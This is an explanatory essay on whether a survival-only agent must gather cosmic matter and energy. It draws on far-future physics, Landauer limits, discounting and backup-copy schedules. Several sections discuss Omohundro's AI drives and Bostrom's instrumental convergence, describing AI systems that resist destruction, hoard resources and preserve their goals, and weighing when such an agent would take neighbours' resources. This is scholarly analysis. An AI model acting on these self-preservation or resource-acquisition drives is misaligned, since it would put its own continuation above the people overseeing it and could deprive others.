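# Does wanting only to survive require gathering cosmic resources? Stellar waste, heat death and the aestivation hypothesis

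## The question and the physics it needs

Physical eschatology studies what known physics implies for the far future of the universe and for anything that might live in it. One of its questions is whether a survival-only agent, meaning a person, machine or civilization whose only final goal is to go on existing, must gather matter and energy on a large scale, and if so, how much and by when. At any given moment, such an agent needs little beyond a body of some kind and its upkeep, meaning the power it spends to keep running and repair what breaks. But its goal has no end date, while stars are using up their fuel and the expansion of space is carrying most galaxies out of reach.

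Even an agent that uses very little power would need a lot of matter to survive for long enough. If it ran on one watt and could turn matter into energy with no loss, it would consume about 35 tonnes of matter to last 10^14 years, roughly until ordinary stars stop forming. To last 10^37 years, a representative guess for the lifetime of the proton, it would need nearly two planets the size of Jupiter. To last 10^65 years, when black holes as heavy as stars evaporate, it would need almost six hundred times the mass that *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives for the whole observable universe. These figures assume constant power use, and they could be much lower if the agent could reduce its power use over time.

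The answer affects how we should expect agents with modest goals to behave. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, so almost any rational agent has a reason to acquire them. In a footnote, they allow that civilizations with bounded goals might "stay at home" and wait, but add that this is risky if expansive civilizations are around. A survival-only agent seems a natural candidate for staying at home. If even this agent has to hoard galaxies, then agents with modest goals may still compete for resources, and knowing that it only wants to survive should not reassure its neighbours much. If it does not have to, then an agent can hold at least one open-ended goal without competing for everything within reach.

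The research behind this question goes back to *Time without end*, in which the physicist Dyson (1979) studied how life might persist in a universe that expands forever. He argued that a finite store of energy could be enough. Prospect's *The science of eternity* credits his article with making the subject more respectable. Dyson held that nobody can calculate the long-range future in detail without including life and intelligence. In *A Dying Universe*, the astrophysicists Adams and Laughlin (1996) deliberately left both out and followed stars, galaxies and black holes. Their timeline is still the usual starting point.

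### A timetable for the universe

Adams and Laughlin count time in "cosmological decades", each ten times as long as the one before. The universe is about 10^10 years old, so it is now in the tenth. Most of the dates below come from Adams and Laughlin. The date for the Sun comes from *Cosmological inhomogeneities, primordial black holes* (2024). Sandberg and colleagues give the date for the coldest background temperature. They also give dates for the isolation of galaxies, as do Krauss and Starkman in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*.

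| Event | Years from now (rounded) |
|---|---|
| The Sun swells into a red giant | 5 × 10^9 |
| Expansion isolates groups of galaxies from one another | 1 to 1.5 × 10^11 |
| The background of space reaches its lowest temperature | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| The smallest red dwarf stars burn out | 10^13 |
| Ordinary star formation ends | 10^14 |
| Galaxies lose most of their stars | 10^19 |
| Protons decay, if they decay at all | 10^37 |
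| Black holes as heavy as stars evaporate | 10^65 |
| The largest black holes have gone | 10^100 |

The Sun will burn out sooner than most stars because it is heavier. Adams and Laughlin estimate that a star burns hydrogen for 10^10 years multiplied by (M/M☉)^−α, where M/M☉ is its mass in units of the Sun's mass and α is between 3 and 4 for light stars. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass therefore lasts 10^13 years or longer. The lightest stars also mix their gas throughout, so they can burn all their hydrogen, whereas the Sun can burn only the hydrogen near its centre. By this estimate, about 80 per cent of all stars ever formed have barely begun to age.

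Galaxies also run short of gas for new stars. At its current rate of star formation, a typical disk galaxy would use up its gas in 5 to 15 billion years. But the rate drops as the gas thins out. If it drops in proportion to the remaining gas, using up all but one solar mass takes about 23 times as long, or 120 to 350 billion years. Dying stars return some of their gas, a little more falls in from outside, and star formation may slow more than proportionally, so Adams and Laughlin settle on a range of 10^12 to 10^14 years. More recent work has not narrowed this much. *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) uses 10^12 to 10^13 years, but it is hardly an independent check because it shares so much of its stellar modelling with Adams and Laughlin. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (2024) takes their estimate to be about 10^13 years,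 describes such timescales as "fairly uncertain" and deliberately leaves a cutoff out of its own model. An agent planning around starlight can therefore rely on the date only to within a factor of a hundred.

After that, about 88 per cent of the mass that went into stars and similar bodies is in white dwarfs, the dense, cooling cores that stars like the Sun leave behind. Chance encounters fling these remnants out of their galaxy over some 10^19 years. Their orbits also shrink as they lose energy to gravitational waves, but this takes around 10^24 years, so most remnants are ejected first. Adams and Laughlin estimate that only 1 to 10 per cent of a galaxy ends up in its central black hole. Unless someone intervenes, a store of dead stars therefore scatters long before it decays.

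Proton decay is the least certain entry. Nobody has observed it, and experiments give only a lower limit on the proton's lifetime. For the simplest kind of decay, Adams and Laughlin expect a lifetime between 10^32 and 10^49 years. They use 10^37 years as a representative value, at which the decaying protons in a white dwarf would release about 400 watts. A more recent review, *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation* (2026), uses 10^34 to 10^36 years, as some theories predict. If protons are stable, ordinary matter might last far longer. *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants* (2024) cites an estimate of up to 10^1100 years for white dwarfs but argues against it. The paper calculates that gravity produces pairs of particles out of the vacuum, which wears white dwarfs and neutron stars away in a finite time even without proton decay. These estimates bear on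 whether a survival-only agent can keep its store, and its own body, as ordinary matter.

Black holes outlast ordinary matter if protons do decay on that schedule. They lose energy as Hawking radiation, a faint glow that quantum theory predicts at their edges, and the time they take to evaporate grows with the cube of their mass. The formula in *Cosmological inhomogeneities, primordial black holes* gives 2 × 10^67 years for a hole of one solar mass. This is two hundred times the figure in the table, a small disagreement by the standards of this subject. For a hole of 10^11 solar masses, the same formula gives 2 × 10^100 years, close to the start of Adams and Laughlin's "Dark Era", when mostly stretched-out light, neutrinos, electrons and positrons are left.

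Their timetable's main omission is accelerating expansion, which they treated as one possibility among several. Krauss and Starkman, writing slightly later, had measurements that supported it. Under a constant acceleration, the distance between two galaxies that gravity does not hold together grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 18 billion years. Beyond about 18 billion light years, a boundary called the horizon, space carries objects away faster than light travels, and no new signal from there can ever reach us. Over 150 billion years, everything outside the local supercluster recedes by a factor of more than 5,000. Groups of galaxies that gravity does hold together, called bound structures, stay whole. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), the standard model of cosmology still predicts endless, accelerating expansion, with a recollapse or a runaway "Big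 Rip" as the alternatives.

All of this assumes that the laws of physics stay the same for 10^100 years, which Adams and Laughlin call an article of faith. They also discuss the possibility that empty space is unstable and could one day change state, altering the constants of nature and destroying everything. Stored fuel would not protect against this, and they could not usefully estimate when it might happen.

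### Entropy, work and the price of erasing a bit

Every physical process conserves energy, but an agent can lose the opportunity to use it. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts are compatible with its overall state, and the second law of thermodynamics holds that total entropy never decreases. A system with a given amount of energy has a maximum entropy. When it reaches that maximum, it has thermalized, meaning that it has settled to a single temperature and no engine can extract work from it alone. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that an engine could still turn into work. A lake at a uniform temperature contains a great deal of heat but, taken by itself, no free energy.

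Negentropy is the gap between a system's actual entropy and its maximum. Dividing that gap by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), expresses it in bits. For example, an engine running between two one-kilogram tanks of water, one at 300 kelvin and the other at 360, can do work until their temperatures are equal. If all of that work goes into erasing computer memory and the waste heat returns to the water, both tanks end at 330 kelvin, and the engine can erase up to about 3.6 × 10^24 bits.

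It matters where an agent puts its waste heat. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, distinguish a heat bath from a reservoir. A heat bath is so large that nothing the agent adds to it changes its temperature. Their main example is the cosmic background radiation, the thermal glow left over from the early universe, now at about 2.7 kelvin. A reservoir is a bounded system that the agent controls, such as a battery or the two tanks of water. An agent can draw work from a reservoir and can also push entropy into one that has not yet reached thermal equilibrium.

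The Landauer limit, which Bennett and colleagues derive in a few steps, connects computation to thermodynamics. A memory bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 removes that entropy from the memory, so by the second law at least as much must appear elsewhere. If it goes into a bath at temperature T, the bath must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. That is about 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit at room temperature and about 3 × 10^−23 joules at 3 kelvin, where one watt is enough for about 3 × 10^22 erasures a second. The minimum heat is proportional to the temperature of the bath, which is the starting point of the aestivation hypothesis, the proposal that civilizations lie dormant until the universe is colder.

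An agent can avoid much of this energy use through reversible computation, which erases nothing. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs all its steps backwards until it is in its original state. In principle, it needs to spend energy only on setting up the input and recording the output. Sandberg and colleagues explain why upkeep would still take some energy. Heat occasionally pushes a stored bit over the energy barrier that holds it in place, and quantum tunnelling can carry it through the barrier even in the cold. Larger, heavier and colder memories fail less often, but they still fail. Correcting an error means erasing it. The agent can delay this by moving the error onto a spare bit, but it eventually runs out of spares and has to reset them. Its hardware also degrades, and Dyson estimated that solid matter flows like a liquid over about 10^65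 years. A mind that wants only to persist, with no interest in new thoughts, would still need energy for these repairs.

Heat death is the state in which no differences remain that could be used to do work. In the nineteenth century, the term meant a universe at one constant temperature. Adams and Laughlin point out that an expanding universe never reaches that state, because its temperature keeps changing, but that it can reach an equally final one in which it keeps expanding and no process generates more entropy. They call this cosmological heat death and place it after 10^100 years at the earliest. Bennett and colleagues apply the term to the matter a civilization can get hold of, once all of it has settled to the same temperature. An agent that has let everything except a small store pass beyond its horizon could reach heat death in this sense much sooner, while stars elsewhere are still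 burning.

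## What a goal of continued existence asks for

Whether such an early end counts as failure depends on what the agent wanted. "Wanting to survive" can mean several things, and some of them require a far larger store of resources than others.

An agent might want to exist on a fixed date, such as a billion years from now. If it exists then, its goal is fully met. Another agent might want its survival to each date to be as probable as possible. This goal does not always determine which plan is best, because an expedition to collect fuel could lower the agent's chance of surviving the next thousand years but raise its chance of surviving the next 10^30. Unless one plan is at least as good as the others at every date, the agent has to decide how much each date matters.

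An agent that maximizes its expected lifetime compares plans by averaging the lifetimes each could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Very long lifetimes dominate this average, so a one-in-a-million chance of 10^30 years beats a guarantee of 10^23. Any plan with some chance of lasting forever has an infinite expected lifetime, so the agent values a 1 per cent chance of lasting forever the same as a 99 per cent chance. An agent that maximizes its chance of never ending prefers the 99 per cent chance, but it is indifferent between lasting a day and lasting 10^100 years.

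An agent might also care, at each moment, only about surviving the next century. It would not look for fuel until it had less than a century's supply left. By then, the expansion of space might have carried most of the fuel out of reach.

### What counts as continuing

All of these goals leave open what has to survive. If a copy counts, the agent can put copies in many places and survive the loss of any one of them. Copies don't help an agent whose original body has to survive, though it can still use extra matter to feed and protect that body. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) points out that software agents could switch bodies, swap memories and redesign their personalities. He suggests that keeping the same final goals might be a key part of survival for such agents.

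On that view, a distant colony whose goals have drifted is a rival, and founding one could shorten the agent's life. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that an institution run by human-level AI could probably prevent drift. It could store its values in many places with digital error correction, wake an unaltered copy of the original mind to judge new situations, and take majority votes among copies with different experiences. The paper claims this could work for millions of years and plausibly trillions, which is still short compared with the far future. An institution that went as far as halting technological progress to protect its values might not develop the means to leave Earth before the Sun destroys it.

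Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument matters for agents that would keep their goals only as a means to something else, but not for an agent that counts keeping its goals as part of surviving, because that agent wants to keep them for their own sake.

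An agent needs the least energy to survive if it counts an inert record of its mind as itself, because it then only has to repair the record. If it counts only a running mind as itself, it also needs energy to think.

An agent can also measure its survival either by the clock or by experience. Sandberg and colleagues note that a mind whose sense of time follows its rate of computation would not notice itself slowing down. They calculate that a civilization the size of a supercluster, working at about 10^−30 kelvin, would need some 10^17 years to radiate away the entropy from erasing a single bit. All of those years count as survival by the clock, but an agent that measures survival by experience gains almost nothing from the pause itself. It benefits only if working slowly lets it get more thought out of the same stored resources.

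### The argument for gathering

The case for gathering matter and energy on a large scale has five premises:

1. The agent's upkeep never falls to zero.
2. The store within its immediate reach is finite.
3. A larger store would let it survive for longer or more safely.
4. Gathering costs less, and adds less risk, than it gains.
5. The agent values what it gains.

If all five are true, the agent should gather, and should continue until one of them stops being true.

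The premise that survival always takes energy holds for an agent that needs a running mind or a repaired record, because correcting errors always uses some. The amount needed could still keep falling towards zero, and whether a finite store could then last forever is a separate question. Local stores are almost certainly finite. But neither premise gives an agent much reason to gather more if it only wants to survive until a near date or only plans a short way ahead, because what it already has may be enough.

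If an agent can turn a mass M entirely into energy, its store is Mc², where c is the speed of light, and the store lasts for Mc² divided by the agent's upkeep. The table uses an upkeep of 10^12 watts, about a twentieth of humanity's present energy use. The mass of the supercluster, a region of 100 megaparsecs, comes from Sandberg and colleagues.

| Store | Mass (kg) | Lifetime at 10^12 watts (years) |
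|---|---|---|
| A rock a little over a kilometre across | 3.5 × 10^12 | 10^10 |
| The Earth | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| The Sun | 2.0 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^27 |
| A supercluster | 3.3 × 10^47 | 9 × 10^44 |

These lifetimes assume constant upkeep, perfect conversion, and that collecting and guarding the store uses no energy. Real fuels yield much less, since fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy. The supercluster figure also assumes that the agent can use every kind of matter. In Sandberg and colleagues' inventory, about 85 per cent of the mass is dark matter and 14 per cent is thin gas between galaxies. The stars alone would sustain the agent for about 8 × 10^42 years.

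The table also assumes that the fuel store itself lasts. If protons last only 10^37 years and the agent cannot outlive them, it needs only enough fuel for that period. At 10^12 watts, this comes to just under two billion solar masses, a small part of a large galaxy. In that case, even an agent that set no end date for its survival would need only a finite amount of fuel.

### Fuel and safety

A larger store is useful as fuel only if the agent lives long enough to use it. Suppose the agent has the same small probability, h, of being destroyed each year. With fuel for L years, its expected lifetime is (1 − e^(−hL))/h, which cannot exceed 1/h. If the risk is one in a billion per year, the limit is a billion years, and the kilometre-sized rock already holds enough fuel to reach 99.995 per cent of it. Replacing the rock with the Sun would add only about 50,000 years to the agent's expected lifetime.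 For the agent to have a good chance of using up an Earth mass, its risk would have to be below about one in 10^22 per year.

An agent that faces ordinary risks should therefore use extra matter for protection before it stockpiles fuel. Bostrom mentions backup systems and perimeter defences, and thinks such projects could easily use more than a planet's worth of resources. They may need much less, depending on how many copies the agent needs and how far apart they must be. Once the agent is very safe, fuel becomes the limit on its lifetime, and large stores begin to matter.

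An agent can reduce its upkeep instead of gathering more. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that agents will want to become more efficient early on, because an improvement takes resources once and benefits them for the rest of their lives. Halving the upkeep in the example doubles every lifetime in the table, just as doubling the store would, without the agent having to leave home. An agent that wants to survive until a fixed date then needs only half as much matter. But an agent that wants the longest expected lifetime now gets twice as many years from each extra kilogram, so it has a stronger reason to gather.

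### Whether gathering pays

The best-known arguments that gathering resources is useful come from work on artificial intelligence. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless these tendencies were explicitly counteracted. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. It has a reason to resist being destroyed, because it would then play no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal. *AI prediction case study 5* concludes that Omohundro's paper strongly supports the claim that a generic AI could end up with these drives, which it distinguishes from the stronger claim that one very likely would.

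Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, including resources, because these raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. An agent that wants only to survive already has self-preservation as its final goal, rather than as a means to something else, so applying the thesis to it only requires showing that resources help it survive and are worth the effort of getting.

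Bostrom thinks cosmic resources are worth gathering mainly because gathering them could come to take very little effort. A civilization that can build self-reproducing probes could colonize much of the observable universe by launching just one successfully, provided nobody else lives there. He argues that even an agent that cares only about its home planet would have a reason to do this, because it could use the extra matter to build stronger defences, and computers to work out better ways to use what it has at home.

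He also describes conditions under which gathering would not be worthwhile. An agent might lack probes that take few resources to build, arrive after others have claimed everything, or avoid a technology that could threaten its own stability. The last possibility deserves more weight for an agent that wants only to survive, since a self-copying machine outside its control could become a threat to it.

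The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take. He also questions the common reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. A drawback is something an agent does not want, so the reply already assumes something about what the agent wants.

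Gallow then asks which choices an agent would favour if its desires were chosen at random, with a number representing how much it wants each way the world could turn out. In any one-off choice between two acts, the agent is as likely to favour one as the other. But he finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in decisions with several stages, towards acts that allow more choices later. In many decisions he also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, or even towards staying alive. For example, suppose an agent gets another choice each time it survives a round of Russian roulette, but the game ends once it takes the safe option. An agent with random desires would often play.

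These results have little bearing on a survival-only agent, because its desires are not random. It would take the safe option. The one-off choices also leave out the main reason to keep a store, since they have no later stage at which an agent could use what it had gathered. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is somewhat more favourable to the thesis. It finds some support for resource acquisition as a convergent goal, insofar as resources make an agent better at pursuing whatever ends it sets itself. It reaches a similar conclusion about information, and relates this to Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. The theorem covers only free information, so Gallow's point about costs still stands, and a survival-only agent has to consider those costs every time it decides whether to gather more.

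For such an agent, the drawbacks of an expedition are the fuel it uses and the danger it adds. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of failing to survive to its target date, and an expedition would halve that chance. The expedition is worthwhile only if launching it adds a risk of less than one in two million. As the agent becomes safer, each new expedition has less danger to remove, but launching it may be just as dangerous as before. A cautious agent could therefore stop gathering resources well before they ran out. If it had dangerous neighbours, however, staying at home would become increasingly risky, and an expedition could be the safer choice.

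### How much is enough

An agent with a limited goal may keep using resources after reaching it. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, it could use more resources to check that it had counted correctly, then check again, and so on. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the agent maximizes expected utility and has nothing better to do, it carries on. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants to survive until a fixed date could keep adding protection until that date.

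The argument depends on the extra resources having no relevant drawback, as Bostrom acknowledges. It also depends on the agent caring about every improvement, however small. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and examines whether accounts based on probability or fit can support the more alarming conclusions. A survival-only agent might count any increase in probability as promoting its goal, or it might want only a 99.99 per cent chance of reaching its date, in which case it could stop once it had that chance. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggests building AI systems with resource demands that others could easily satisfy, and a threshold is one way to give an agent such demands.

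Bounded utility, a ceiling on how much the agent can value any outcome, has a weaker effect than a threshold. Suppose the agent values a lifetime of L years at L/(L + 10^9). This value approaches 1 as L grows but never reaches it, so more life is always better. With an Earth mass and an upkeep of 10^12 watts, the agent is already within 6 × 10^−14 of the ceiling, so it would risk immediate destruction to gain a solar mass only if the risk was below about 6 in 10^14. An agent that maximized its expected lifetime would accept the same gamble with any chance of success better than one in 333,000, because the Sun is 333,000 times as heavy as the Earth.

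Discounting has much the same effect as a constant risk of destruction. If the agent discounts future years at a constant rate r, a lifetime of L years is worth (1 − e^(−rL))/r, which is the formula for expected lifetime with r in place of h. At 0.1 per cent a year, the first 10,000 years contain 99.995 per cent of the value the agent could ever obtain. Running at 10^12 watts for those years would take about 3,500 tonnes of matter.

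Bostrom argues that discounting would not by itself make an agent stop expanding. The present value of resources obtained in the distant future shrinks towards zero, but so does the present value of what the agent gives up to obtain them. This holds when a survival-only agent spends fuel to gain fuel, because the fuel spent and the fuel gained both affect its lifetime at the far end. It does not hold for risk, because the danger of launching an expedition is immediate, while the extra years begin only when the existing store runs out. With an Earth mass in store, that is 1.7 × 10^22 years away. Even at a discount rate of one part in a billion per year, the agent would divide the value of those years by a number with more than seven trillion digits, so almost any immediate risk would outweigh them.

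Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to discount the future very little, because such civilizations will have reduced the dangers that make discounting sensible, and because those that discount heavily will not attempt projects that take millions of years. They also cite an argument that it makes sense to discount the prices of goods but not value itself. An agent that discounts by experienced time can also sleep through a long wait and lose almost nothing. These are reasons to expect patience from the civilizations that expand, but they do not show that a survival-only agent must be patient, since an impatient one could live quietly on a small store of resources.

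The table sets out what each version of the goal implies for a larger store, assuming that upkeep cannot fall below some fixed level.

| What the agent wants | Value of more fuel | Value of more protection |
|---|---|---|
| To exist on a fixed date | None beyond the fuel needed for that date | Positive until the date, unless it has a threshold |
| The best chance of reaching each date | Positive, because it makes later dates reachable | Positive at every date |
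| The longest expected lifetime | Proportional to the years it is likely to add | Very large once the agent has a large store |
| The best chance of never ending | None, because no finite store lasts forever | None, for the same reason |
| To survive the near future | None beyond the fuel for that period | Positive, but only against near dangers |
| A long life, with discounting or a ceiling | Soon close to zero | Positive, but only worth small risks |

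If an agent wants only to exist forever and is certain that every finite store of resources runs out, neither gathering nor anything else can help it. But if it gives even a small probability to physics that would allow endless survival, only those possibilities matter to it, and it should gather whatever would help in them.

Much of the recent criticism of instrumental convergence is about degree. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, splits Bostrom's thesis into the same two claims as Gallow and treats them separately. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that even if many agents would pursue power, they would not necessarily pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. Most people sometimes pursue money without trying to acquire all of it. The same distinction applies to survival. Agents that use 10^12 watts and want to survive could have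 reason to collect anything from a few thousand tonnes of matter to a supercluster.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that nation-states seek power without destroying every competitor. One reason they suggest is that a state may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other states. An agent that wants only to survive has no such concern. It would leave its neighbours alone only if taking their resources were too dangerous or gained it too little.

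An agent may also be unsure which of these goals it has, or whether a drifted colony would count as itself. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization uncertain about its ultimate values might hedge, especially if it must plan its colonization early and cannot change the plan later. A survival-only agent could wait billions of years to decide what survival means to it, but it would have to start gathering sooner because the matter it might want is moving out of reach. It therefore has some reason to collect more than its most modest goal requires.

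## Surviving accidents by keeping copies

An agent with plenty of fuel can still die in an accident long before using it up. If its probability of dying each year is a constant µ, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − µ)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 4 in 100,000. Better protection can reduce µ but never to zero. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) points out that, given enough time, anyone's head will be lost to quantum tunnelling.

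Their remedy is to keep copies in different places and replace any that fail with copies of the survivors. This helps only an agent that counts a copy as itself. If each of N copies has an independent chance µ of failing in a given year, the chance that they all fail in the same year is µ^N. With µ = 0.01, that is one in 10,000 for two copies and one in ten billion for five.

A fixed number of copies is enough to survive until any date set in advance, but not forever, because µ^N is still a constant risk, though much smaller than µ. To reach 10^100 years with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the agent in this example needs 53 copies.

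### How slowly the copies can multiply

An agent that wants some chance of surviving forever has to keep adding copies. If it has N(t) copies in year t, its chance is the infinite product

P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

This is above zero if the yearly risks µ^N(t) add up to a finite total and none of them equals 1. Adding one copy a year is enough, as *Survival Strategies* (2008) also found for data on hard drives, but the agent would then have a trillion copies after a trillion years. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that far fewer will do. They set N(t) = log_a(t), which means adding one copy each time the agent's age multiplies by a. The proof takes four steps:

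1. The risk in year t is µ^(log_a t).
2. The logarithm of this to base a is log_a(t) × log_a(µ), which is also the logarithm of t^(log_a µ). The risk is therefore t^(log_a µ).
3. If a lies between 1 and 1/µ, then log_a µ is less than −1, so the risk is 1/t^b for some b greater than 1.
4. The sum of 1/t^b over all years is finite when b is greater than 1, because the area under the curve is finite.

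The formula gives zero copies in year 1, so the agent has to start with a few extra. Adding a fixed number of copies or rounding to whole numbers changes each year's risk by at most a fixed factor, so a finite total risk stays finite.

When µ = 0.01, a logarithmic schedule works only if a is below 100. If the agent added a copy only each time its age grew a thousandfold, its risk would fall as 1/t^(2/3). Those risks add up without limit, so the agent would be certain to die eventually. There is no slowest schedule that works, because the agent can always delay one more step by accepting a slightly lower chance of survival.

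For a worked example, take µ = 0.01 and N(t) = 2 + log10(t). The yearly risk is then 10^−4/t².

| Age (years) | Copies | Risk of losing all of them that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10^−4 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10^−10 |
| 10^12 | 14 | 10^−28 |
| 10^37 | 39 | 10^−78 |
| 10^100 | 102 | 10^−204 |

Over all time, the risks add up to 10^−4 × π²/6, or about 0.00016, so an agent that follows this schedule has a better than 99.98 per cent chance of never losing all its copies to independent accidents.

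Maintaining the copies also takes little work. The agent has to replace about µN copies a year and add one each time its age grows tenfold. With 14 copies, that means one replacement about every seven years. Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for the copying rate tends to 1/µ, which would mean turning each surviving copy into 100 every year. This looks like a mistake, because a fraction 1 − µ of the copies survives each year, so the rate should tend to 1/(1 − µ), or about 1.01.

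### Repair times and falling risks

All of this depends on prompt repairs. Sandberg and Armstrong assume that copying takes much less time than usually passes between losses, but distance delays repairs. If the copies are ten light years apart, the agent cannot learn of a loss for ten years, and each copy has a nearly 10 per cent chance of failing in that time. An extra copy then cuts the risk about tenfold instead of a hundredfold, so the agent needs roughly twice as many copies. Copies in galaxies millions of light years apart could not usefully repair one another unless each site was already very safe.

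The agent may also become safer over time. In an example in *Survival Strategies*, each year's risk is about 60 per cent of the previous year's. The agent's chance of surviving forever without copies then equals its chance of surviving two and a half years at the original risk.

Sandberg and Armstrong consider a slower decline, µ(t) = kt^−α, where k and α are constants. If α is greater than 1, the risks add up to a finite total, so even a single body has a chance of lasting forever. If α is less than 1, they conclude that the number of copies must grow at least in proportion to (1 − α) log t.

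Sandberg and Armstrong's rule requires more copies than the agent needs if it repairs them at fixed intervals, such as once a year. With N copies, the yearly risk of losing them all is k^N/t^(αN). The total risk over all time is finite whenever αN is greater than 1, so any fixed number of copies above 1/α is enough. With α = 1/2 and k = 0.01, three copies face a total risk of less than three in a million. The rule comes from rescaling time so that the risk per unit stays constant, which means each successive unit covers more years. It therefore suits an agent that repairs its copies less often as the danger falls.

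A risk such as quantum tunnelling may never fall below some minimum, in which case the agent would eventually have to start adding copies again, though it could do so very slowly. If each copy's risk had fallen to 10^−20 a year, a second copy would cut the combined risk to 10^−40.

### Storing a goal without errors

A backup is only useful if it stays accurate. The lock-in report from Forethought, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, separates small errors from large accidents. Damage to single bits is usually independent, so a computer can store several copies of each bit and take a majority vote, which makes the chance of a wrong result fall exponentially with the number of copies. More efficient codes can make errors in long messages as rare as the agent likes while increasing storage by only a small constant factor. For computation, the agent can run each step on several machines and pass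 on the most common result. Keeping the error rate constant in a calculation of w steps takes about w log w operations, which is manageable even when w is huge.

When Forethought's report appeared on an online forum, a commenter named Trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte (10^15 bytes) would need to survive a billion years with less than a 1 per cent chance of error. Finnveden used a published error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10^−11 per bit per day, and assumed that the machine resets every bit to the majority value among its copies once a day. A bit stored once has a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. Storing every bit three times still leaves about a million errors in the petabyte, but storing it five times gives a 99.99 per cent chance of no errors.

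For larger accidents, such as an earthquake, he imagined five sites, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being lost on any day and each rebuilt within a day. The chance that at least one site is working at all times over a billion years is 99.96 per cent. Keeping five repeats at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage. By the same method, a trillion years would take seven repeats at each of six sites, or 42 times the original storage, which is less than twice as much for a period a thousand times as long.

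The calculation assumes that someone keeps supplying electricity and new hardware. Finnveden notes that error correction would not save a hard drive that sat untouched until it lost its magnetism.

Trammell worried that a civilization devoting 24/25 of its storage to redundancy might lose out to rivals. He suggested that even a civilization without rivals might accept some risk of its values drifting in return for ten times the storage. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would need this much redundancy. An agent that wants only to survive has little use for spare storage, so losing storage to redundancy matters to it mainly if it has competitors.

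Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a harder problem. He imagined a civilization committed to maximizing pleasure, in which an AI finds a convincing argument for a more efficient way to produce it. The argument is wrong, but the civilization's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it. Majority voting would not help, because the copies would all make the same mistake. A survival-only agent could make a similar mistake if it accepted an argument that some process using fewer resources would still count as its survival.

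Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested having many different minds review such arguments under different conditions. A civilization could also bar its AIs from anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this a bad idea.

### Accidents that strike every copy

A shared flaw in reasoning is one example of a common-mode risk, which would destroy all the copies at once, so making more copies doesn't reduce it. Suppose this risk is one in a billion per year and µ is still 0.01. Five copies bring the risk from independent accidents down to a tenth of the common-mode risk, so a sixth would barely reduce the total. Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks to dominate in practice. Archivists have a similar problem, and *Understanding Data Survivability in Archival Storage Systems* (2012) offers a framework for estimating how rare, large-scale events affect data held in several places.

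Keeping copies far apart makes many of the risks to them independent. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one city but not those on another continent. For disasters that affect the whole Earth, Forethought cites an estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century, or roughly one in a million per year. It argues that a civilization of AIs would face much less danger, partly because biological pandemics would not affect them. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the planet mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power or a few years of stored energy.

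To outlive the Sun, such a civilization would have to leave Earth. But Forethought thinks that if survival were its only reason for leaving, the civilization could stay within a few solar systems, a few light years apart and in regular contact. According to the report, a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside alien civilizations, though the estimate given with more confidence is only "at least 20%". Both estimates are judgements rather than calculations. Finnveden also accepted in the forum discussion that competition between several powers could prevent this kind of stability in practice.

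Some risks are only partly shared. In a toy example, Sandberg and Armstrong suppose that a fraction r of the copies always survive or perish together, while the rest are independent. If r is one half, the agent needs 26 copies to be as safe as it would be with 14 independent ones. Even if it had to square the 14, it would need only 196 copies, which still wouldn't take much matter.

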